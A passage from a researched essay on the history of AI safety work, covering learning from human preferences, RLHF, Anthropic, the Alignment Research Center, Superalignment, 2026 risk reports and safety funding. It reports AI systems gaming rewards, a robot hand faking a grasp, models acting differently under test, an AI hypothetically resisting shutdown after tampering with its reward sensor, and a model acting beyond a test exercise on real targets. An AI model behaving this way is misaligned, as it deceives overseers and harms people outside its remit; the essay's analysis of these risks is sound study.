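where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the totals matters. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's actual choice, so a confident mistake costs a lot.

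If the predictor gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. After a choice of B, training lowers A's total and raises B's, each in proportion to 0.73, the probability the predictor gave A. If training moved each total by exactly that amount, the totals would become 1.27 and 1.73, and the predicted probability of B would rise to 0.61. In practice the totals come from a network with many adjustable numbers, so one correction also changes the scores of similar clips that no person has seen, which saves human time.

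Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, which in this example lowers the first prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. Without this assumption, a single mistake by a rater could distort the predictor. They trained several predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

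They first tested the method on tasks with a known reward formula, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons from people. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than ordinary training because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

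Christiano and colleagues then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no one had written a formula. This took 900 comparisons between video clips and less than an hour of a person's time. They judged the clips themselves, and each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general finding. Training on an Atari game cost only about $25 in computing, plus $36 in labour at the American minimum wage.

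One failure resembled the boat's. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start and then let the agent practise alone, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so the rallies never ended. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. That does not help when the person is fooled, because the method rewards whatever people approve of, and they can judge only what they see. In another experiment that OpenAI described that year, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

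DeepMind researchers addressed this difficulty in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed training AI assistants to help people judge work too complicated to judge alone. The proposal depends on the assistants being trustworthy, which researchers were still trying to ensure in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center

Amodei and Christiano both left OpenAI around the start of 2021, but they drew different conclusions about what safety research needed. Amodei wanted to build the largest models. He founded Anthropic that year with his sister Daniela, Brown, Chris Olah, Jack Clark and other former colleagues. He later said that while making the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power but would also need alignment. He denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with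 Microsoft, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could carry out your own with people you trusted.

Anthropic is a good example of a company founded by people who were already worried about AI risk. Amodei and Olah had been writing about AI accidents since 2016, years before they co-founded it. GPT-3 seems to have changed their estimate of how soon the risks would matter.

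Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". By building AI responsibly and selling it, the company is supposed to raise the standard that customers, governments and rivals expect of every AI company. Anthropic could do this without winning the race, which adds a benefit to the 2015 race argument. But in October 2026, Amodei wrote in a reply to the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the strategy is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier.

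*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin had listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. Calvin said this version dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, filters against biological weapons that also block harmless requests, and a delay to its model Mythos. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other episodes better.

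Amodei's costly decisions are fair evidence that he is sincere, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, accepts that they were costly. But they don't resolve Calvin's main point. A company that must stay at the frontier to have influence cannot stop when its rivals don't. The promise to stop was the part of the old policy that would have mattered most in an emergency.

Christiano instead wanted to work on theory, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that trains no frontier models. Its first major report, in late 2021, imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond after it has gone. The system may know this, but if people reward it for answers that match the picture, it will learn to tell them that the diamond is safe. The report asked how to train a system to tell people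 what it knows rather than what they would believe. The robot hand had misled people in the same way, but in this case they have no way of checking. The center offered prizes for solutions and received many proposals, but no complete answer.

The center also started a team to test other people's models for dangerous abilities. That team became METR, the evaluator that later investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI.

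### From the backflip to ChatGPT

Meanwhile OpenAI had replaced the video clips with text. A person compares two replies to the same request, and the reward predictor learns from these comparisons to score whole replies. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model to write replies that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the adjusted model from producing odd strings of words that the predictor overrates. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) credits Christiano with inventing it.

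A language model trained only to continue text may answer a question with three more questions, as if continuing a list. RLHF trained models to do what users asked. Early in 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same method, that November.

Critics within the safety movement say that a technique meant to make AI safe turned a research curiosity into a product, and so set off the rush that safety researchers feared. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper on the technique, gives this criticism some support. It is open about the fact that a more obedient system would also be more useful, describing itself as a step towards "practical applications of deep RL" and suggesting that communicating goals better could widen the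 reach of machine learning.

Christiano replied in 2023 that RLHF had probably sped things up only slightly, because other developers would soon have found a way to make language models follow instructions. Earlier research partly supports this. Researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, and Google had found by 2021 that a model could learn to follow instructions from examples alone. He also argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, with a more sudden jump later. That is harder to assess, since a delay would also have given safety researchers more time.

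The defenders also argue that the method protects people. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, observes that researchers whose real concern was future AGI had produced some of the most effective ways of keeping current models from writing malware or giving instructions for biological weapons. Without this training, a chatbot would have been less useful to customers and would have given more help to someone planning a poisoning.

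The timing of ChatGPT's release suggests the critics are partly blaming the wrong thing. OpenAI already had the technique years earlier. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, the company released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." If this account is right, competition between two companies founded by worried people hurried the product out. The extra danger from racing, which OpenAI's founders never tried to estimate, had become real, and Anthropic had added to it without releasing anything.

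### Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Leike, who had joined from DeepMind. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

Because the pledge was based on the computing power OpenAI had up to then, its share of the total would shrink as the company added more. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later, the pledge would be 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total. Even so, it was a larger commitment than any rival had announced. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

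In the team's best-known experiment, the small model GPT-2 supplied the labels for training the far more capable GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. The labels were often wrong, but GPT-4 still did much better than GPT-2. With one change to the training, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test a system with a reason to exploit its supervisor's mistakes, such as one trying to deceive the people overseeing it.

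The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike publicly complained about OpenAI's priorities when he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance staff that April, told Goldman in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Some of the others left after he did, so his count is partly second-hand, but he named eight people who had recently left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could continue similar work. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

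This record is evidence that OpenAI did not set up the team only for show. A company that wanted just a display of concern would probably not have put its chief scientist in charge or recruited people so likely to resign in protest. But the record also shows that the company's interest in safety research reached its limit when the research competed with products for computers.

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company said that superintelligence would be its first product, and that selling nothing before then would keep commercial pressure from affecting its safety work. Investors soon put in $1 billion, and by April 2025 they valued the company at about $32 billion, although it had no product and had published almost no research.

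Investors who pay that much expect a return, so the pressure has only been postponed. The plan was also open to a technical objection. If a laboratory shows nobody its system until the system is superintelligent, no one, including the laboratory, can learn from smaller failures in the meantime. In late 2025, after Gross had left for Meta, Sutskever said he had come to see more value in introducing people to powerful AI gradually.

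### What the safety teams were doing in 2026

Much of these teams' work is now testing finished models and monitoring them in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how many separate things a company has to believe before it can call a model safe. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without people noticing, and that the faults it knows about are unlikely to cause much damage. It also argues that it would probably have found a severe fault running through all of a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and containment would probably stop most attempts at harm. Anthropic lists ways these arguments could be wrong. For example, a model may recognise tests and behave better in them, or its abilities may change suddenly as developers make it larger.

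In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, adds that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

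METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

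So in the summer of 2026, the strongest reason for calm was the models' limited abilities rather than the safety teams' work. The companies were working to remove those limits, and a safety case that rests on what a model cannot do gets weaker with each more capable model. METR examined how quickly this might happen in a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

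A test in the same summer gives some idea of how well alignment training works without other protections. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Training had kept the model within bounds about four times out of five, which is useful in a product with other layers of protection but would not be nearly enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

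People disagree about how far to trust METR's reviews. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic's employees and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR had disclosed that it shares a building with some of the AI companies' staff. For the October review, it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR stated that Anthropic had removed nothing and that no conclusion had changed. The text of the review also suggests that METR was not lenient towards its friends, although Gyges is right that METR could not have made Anthropic act on the findings. In September, Amodei had promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, which would give them better evidence but no more authority.

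Even with more staff, an evaluator would lack good ways to test models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science is ready, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests. That would be another case of reward hacking, in which models exploit a faulty measure written by safety researchers.

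The people who developed learning from human preferences no longer agree on how well such methods will work. Legg gave his 70 per cent chance of success in 2023. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had more than a 50 per cent chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The two estimates are not quite comparable, since Legg was judging the whole field's chances by 2028 and Christiano was judging each approach separately.

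By then Christiano had gone back to OpenAI, this time as an overseer, joining its nonprofit board and the committee responsible for safety and security in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it chose to, and he advised the public to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify.

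## How insiders' concern moved research funding

Companies paid for their own safety teams, but researchers at universities and independent institutes needed donors, and in 2015 they had very few. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million that year. In 2026 a single grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, is on course to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, about 500 times those two institutes' combined budget in 2015. Grants have dates and amounts, and some grant-makers published their reasons, so anyone can check whether insiders' views came before the money and helped bring it in.

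Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whom Altman had wanted as one of OpenAI's five governors. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation and led it for years. He designed it to put great weight on its leaders' personal judgment, and in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) he wrote that his shift from sceptic to advocate was "a major factor" in the organisation taking up AI risk. This leaves open what changed Karnofsky's mind, and how much of that was due to insiders.

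### Karnofsky's doubts, 2007 to 2012

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which recommends charities with proven results. He described this in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He learned of the idea from people who later joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He accepted much of what they told him. Very powerful AI seemed possible to him, and he saw no particular reason to assume it would share human values.

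Karnofsky held back because of who was making the argument. MIRI had no impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise, which he considered the most important fact about it. He assumed that any important topic has a community of experts, and that if those experts were ignoring MIRI, they probably had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. He became more doubtful because MIRI's staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

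In 2011 Karnofsky began looking for the objection he assumed the experts had, and thought he had found it in the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, as route-planning software does, while an agent acts on its answer. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be agents. Karnofsky thought people could build tools instead, and friends in technical jobs often found this intuitive. He published the objection in 2012 as part of a long criticism of MIRI.

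### What changed his mind

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. They didn't seem to him to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he started out 70 per cent confident that experts had a strong counterargument, and that he had an 80 per cent chance of hearing it by asking around if it existed. The chance that a counterargument exists and he misses it is then 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the chance that there is none is 0.3. If he hears nothing, his confidence should fall to 0.14 / 0.44, or about 32 per cent. But if busy experts would have explained themselves to him only 30 per cent of the time, it should fall only to about 62 per cent. The size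 of the drop depends on whether he asked the right people and whether they would have answered.

Open Philanthropy began a short investigation in January 2014 and published notes of conversations with Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, all professors and senior computer scientists. In June, Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful". He wrote this before *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book cannot have started the change.

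The book did speed it up. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it won a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed there was a problem. The published criticisms did not convince Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. Friends told him many points in the book were new to their colleagues.

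Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that experts were not holding back a decisive objection, though he knew the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. He had also learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools and made any system hard to inspect. He was right to give up the tool argument, since the companies have since built agents in large numbers.

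Karnofsky was persuaded because he changed his view of the people who rejected the case for concern. The case itself had barely changed since 2007, and insiders' warnings played little part. Insiders did contribute to his change of view in 2013, when they had little to say on the subject. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. That may have been true, but it also removed the outside check he had relied on. He said he would in future ask for less proof that an odd-sounding idea was being ignored rather than refuted.

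### An adviser from industry

One insider, Dario Amodei, had a more direct influence. He and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, advised Open Philanthropy on science, and both had joined Karnofsky at a meeting with MIRI in 2013. By August 2015, when Open Philanthropy published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), Amodei was a researcher at Baidu, where Andrew Ng was chief scientist.

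Amodei influenced the report in several places. Open Philanthropy relied partly on him to judge how eminent the signatories of the open letter were. He suggested that if one country gained an advantage in AI, it could upset relations between nuclear powers, and called this perhaps one of the most serious and least studied risks. He and Steinhardt also proposed research on getting systems to learn people's values instead of having programmers write them down. Two years later, Amodei and Christiano were doing this kind of research using pairs of video clips.

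Jaan Tallinn talked to GiveWell about AI risk in 2011, when he was a major donor to MIRI. MIRI's budget was so small that a few gifts from one software millionaire could fund much of the field. The money he later gave for the Puerto Rico conference may have been his most effective spending, because two much richer donors acted on what happened there.

### Musk's $10 million

Elon Musk was one of them. On 15 January 2015 CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, announced that Musk had given $10 million for mainly technical research on safe and beneficial AI. The Future of Life Institute ran the programme. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), the institute said that wide agreement on the open letter had moved Musk to give, and quoted him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

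The letter may explain when Musk gave and to whom, but not why he was worried, since he had been calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons five months earlier. Many of the signatories had also agreed to a position much milder than his. His gift shows that a mild public statement by respected researchers can lead a donor with much stronger fears to give money.

Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the institute announced awards totaling about $7 million to 37 of them. Some projects were closely related to AI accidents. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Dietterich studied how a system could recognize a situation it was not built for. Others dealt with autonomous weapons, jobs or policy.

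Open Philanthropy paid $1,186,000 of this, about a sixth. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, it contributed because Musk's money could not cover all the good proposals. Amodei joined the panel that chose the winners. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and 10 of them advanced, probably because of his support. Four of those 10 won grants.

Karnofsky's first reaction to Musk's gift was to wonder whether he had come too late. He had only just become convinced that the cause mattered, and if everyone else had too, it would no longer need his help. Over the following year he decided that his help was still needed.

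### What "accident risks" meant in 2016

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. The organisation chose causes based on how much was at stake, how few other people were working on them and whether money could help. Karnofsky saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but feared misuse and accidents.

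The accidents that concerned him were global catastrophes, a narrower category than the accidents that worry a maker of self-driving cars. He said these risks did not apply to the systems of 2016. He expected capable, goal-directed systems to pursue their goals in increasingly effective and unpredictable ways. Harm could come from a badly specified goal or from distributional shift, two of the problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would soon illustrate with its cleaning robot. Testers might miss the fault because clever and harmful behaviour can look alike, or because the fault appeared only in the complicated conditions of real use. Companies racing to release their products might also not take enough care.

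He gave one example, an extreme form of reward hacking. A reinforcement-learning system that could act outside a video game, and that learned well enough, might tamper with its own reward sensor so that it always showed the maximum. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing the sensor back. Karnofsky pointed out that this is a formally correct solution to the problem its designers had set.

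He thought such a catastrophe was unlikely overall, partly because people would work to prevent it, and he thought his estimate might change a good deal within a year. Open Philanthropy took up the cause because the possible damage was so large. Many of its critics and some of its allies believed it was making a stronger claim.

Before publishing, he and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy asked to speak to 35 AI researchers they did not know well, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. About three-quarters were tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Open Philanthropy found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most of those it spoke to had not thought much about the risks. But a few prominent researchers it suspected were very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards sympathetic researchers. The conversations were confidential,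 so nobody else can check the summary.

Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber" with its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism movement, and his post gives some grounds for this concern. When *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out that June, he added a link to it as a guide to the technical work worth doing. Three of its six authors, Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt, were Open Philanthropy advisers by early the next year. They were well qualified to advise, but the same small group was helping to explain the danger, list the research problems and guide the funding.

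### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's first large grants went to professors. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, its biggest grant in the field until then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million to MIRI that October, also over three years. OpenAI therefore received eight times as much as MIRI, which had been warning about AI risk since before 2007.

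In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it was paying mainly for a partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied risk. It also hoped that safety research at a leading laboratory would give the subject legitimacy and create jobs for people who wanted to work on it. This is a donor's version of the race argument, which holds that since somebody will build the technology, it is worth paying to have a voice with a likely builder.

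Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties mattered to the reasoning as well as to appearances. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its plan, and it said this judgment rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked for OpenAI. The advisers may well have been right, and OpenAI's later success suggests that they were, at least about its importance. But a funder that wanted a disinterested opinion would have asked someone else to confirm their view, and Open Philanthropy did say that it had talked to other laboratories and safety organisations. Open Philanthropy, not OpenAI, proposed the larger deal, after OpenAI approached it about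 money for safety research.

From August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and took most of the old ones off its website. It still recorded them internally, but outsiders assessing a grant could not use those records. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, which she had co-founded. Insiders had helped to persuade him when he was an outside funder, and joining Anthropic made him an insider by the definitions used here.

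### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety, security and training new researchers has grown about sixfold in two years. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

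Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with the founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman.

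Coefficient Giving gave reasons for the August surge other than the summer's break-ins, which had happened just before it. Its head of AI safety grants had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid technical progress, agents that write software, the AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. The organisation also expected many new donors and wanted research groups to be large enough to use their money well. It had started shortening its procedures in the spring, before the break-ins. By 2026 a grant-maker could form a view by using AI researchers' products, without having to find out what the researchers privately thought, as Open Philanthropy had to in 2015.

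Much of the expected money will come from people who built those products. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. In September, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Neither company had listed its shares at the time, but Anthropic has since done so.

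Only part of this money will go to AI safety. AI workers gave $40 million this year to improve the lives of farm animals after a popular technology podcast took up the subject (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving will commit in 2026. Insiders who fear AI may give a larger share, but a pledge to give to charity does not commit them to a particular cause.

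Company and government funds have been much smaller. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, including money from Tallinn and other philanthropists. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The companies spend far more on their own safety staff and computing, but that spending does not appear in any grant record, and the companies decide what counts as safety.

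### Whether AI money biases the research

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn at Skype, and both were funding research on AI risk long before AI had made many people rich, so their concern did not originate in AI profits. But Tallinn invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both are now heavily exposed to the value of AI companies, as are the companies' staff and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

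Donors who hold shares in AI companies are unlikely to pay researchers to say that AI is harmless, because a belief in AI's enormous power, for good or ill, suits their investments well enough. Their shareholdings are more likely to bias which remedies they fund. Research on alignment, testing and monitoring lets companies keep building AI, while a campaign to stop them would cost shareholders a great deal. These donors therefore have a financial reason to prefer the research, though they may also sincerely think it the better use of money.

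In 2016, Karnofsky already thought that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that point, because it might slow useful systems that posed few risks or drive research abroad. He worried that people paid to study misuse would have a motive to attract attention and so bring on regulation too early. Altman had asked for regulation the year before. Open Philanthropy had no equity in OpenAI, so share ownership doesn't explain Karnofsky's view well. His contacts in the industry explain it better, though his reasons were also respectable.

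The funders have answered the charge of bias in several ways. Karnofsky argued that a donor who kept away from AI researchers would do more harm, by backing work that the field did not respect or by encouraging alarming stories in the press. He also said that Open Philanthropy would not have joined Musk's programme if staff without technical training had been choosing the winners. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, Open Philanthropy said it had no institutional view on AI because its staff and grantees often disagree. They do disagree, but Open Philanthropy chose to hire or fund them.

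A better answer is that the money has paid for work that embarrassed an AI company. Coefficient Giving boasts of Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation. In 2026 it also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, as the Against Malaria Foundation (2026) announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*. Nobody at Coefficient Giving will get rich from those shares, but they will buy more nets if they rise in value, so a conscientious grant-maker still has a reason to want AI companies to prosper.

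Dependence on one donor may distort research more than the donor's investments do. In a note to its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy explained that a funder providing most of an organisation's money must either give guidance that no one else balances or leave the organisation accountable to almost nobody. It said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's income, but less so with its share of other AI-risk groups' income. Open Philanthropy has since become much larger, and it encourages its grantees to ask for more.

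Stan adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Chen asked colleagues how likely the companies were to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years. One passed on a chatbot's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter, because it would probably mean that AI had stalled and safety research was less urgent. That holds if disappointing products cause the crash, but a crash caused by a serious accident would cut off the funding just when people most wanted independent investigators.

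### What would have happened without the grants

Grant records show who received money, and sometimes why, but not what the recipients would have done without it. Open Philanthropy tried harder than most funders to find out, in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, a review of the money it had added to Musk's programme.

About eight of the 37 projects had fallen below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well, but the institute might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other teams' budgets. Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who would quite possibly have done similar work regardless. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the whole programme, but Open Philanthropy thought its contribution had probably made little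 difference to such totals. The review reports the judgments of two staff members, one of whom, Daniel Dewey, had helped run the programme. Its modest conclusions are therefore more believable than generous ones would have been.

Funding may also have attracted more funding. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to put similar language into a call for proposals. The same publicity may have contributed to a military research programme on AI systems that explain their decisions, but Open Philanthropy had no evidence of a link.

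The case that Open Philanthropy made a difference is stronger for 2016 and 2017. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, said that few other funders had entered the field in the year after Karnofsky's announcement, although he had thought it might become crowded. By then Open Philanthropy had also made a large grant to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal and was planning fellowships for doctoral students. Nobody else was obviously ready to pay for this work if it had stayed out. Open Philanthropy also promised to ask whether its partnership with OpenAI had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. That influence is much harder to judge, because Amodei and Christiano already worked there and would have argued for safety research even without Karnofsky on the board.

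Musk's programme also made Open Philanthropy more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety to win a grant and then carry on as before. In 2015 researchers competed for $7 million, in awards averaging around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. The temptation to relabel work is much greater with $1 billion on offer, and a funder that approves grants within two weeks has less time to notice.

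## What surveys show about industry and academic opinion

Reporters quote Altman, Musk and Amodei partly because they are famous and partly because they are worried, so their warnings are weak evidence of what ordinary AI researchers think. Surveys are better evidence. Sceptics have run some, notably Oren Etzioni in 2016, but the longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that put nearly the same questions to researchers who had published machine-learning papers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the previous section, helped to pay for the work. Grace (2025) said in *FAQ* that results from a fourth round, held in 2024, were coming soon.

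### What machine-learning authors expect

For the main question, respondents were asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In the October 2023 survey, the median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5 per cent chance, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent. Amodei's public estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, for a slightly different kind of catastrophe, therefore puts him above most of the field but within a large minority. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

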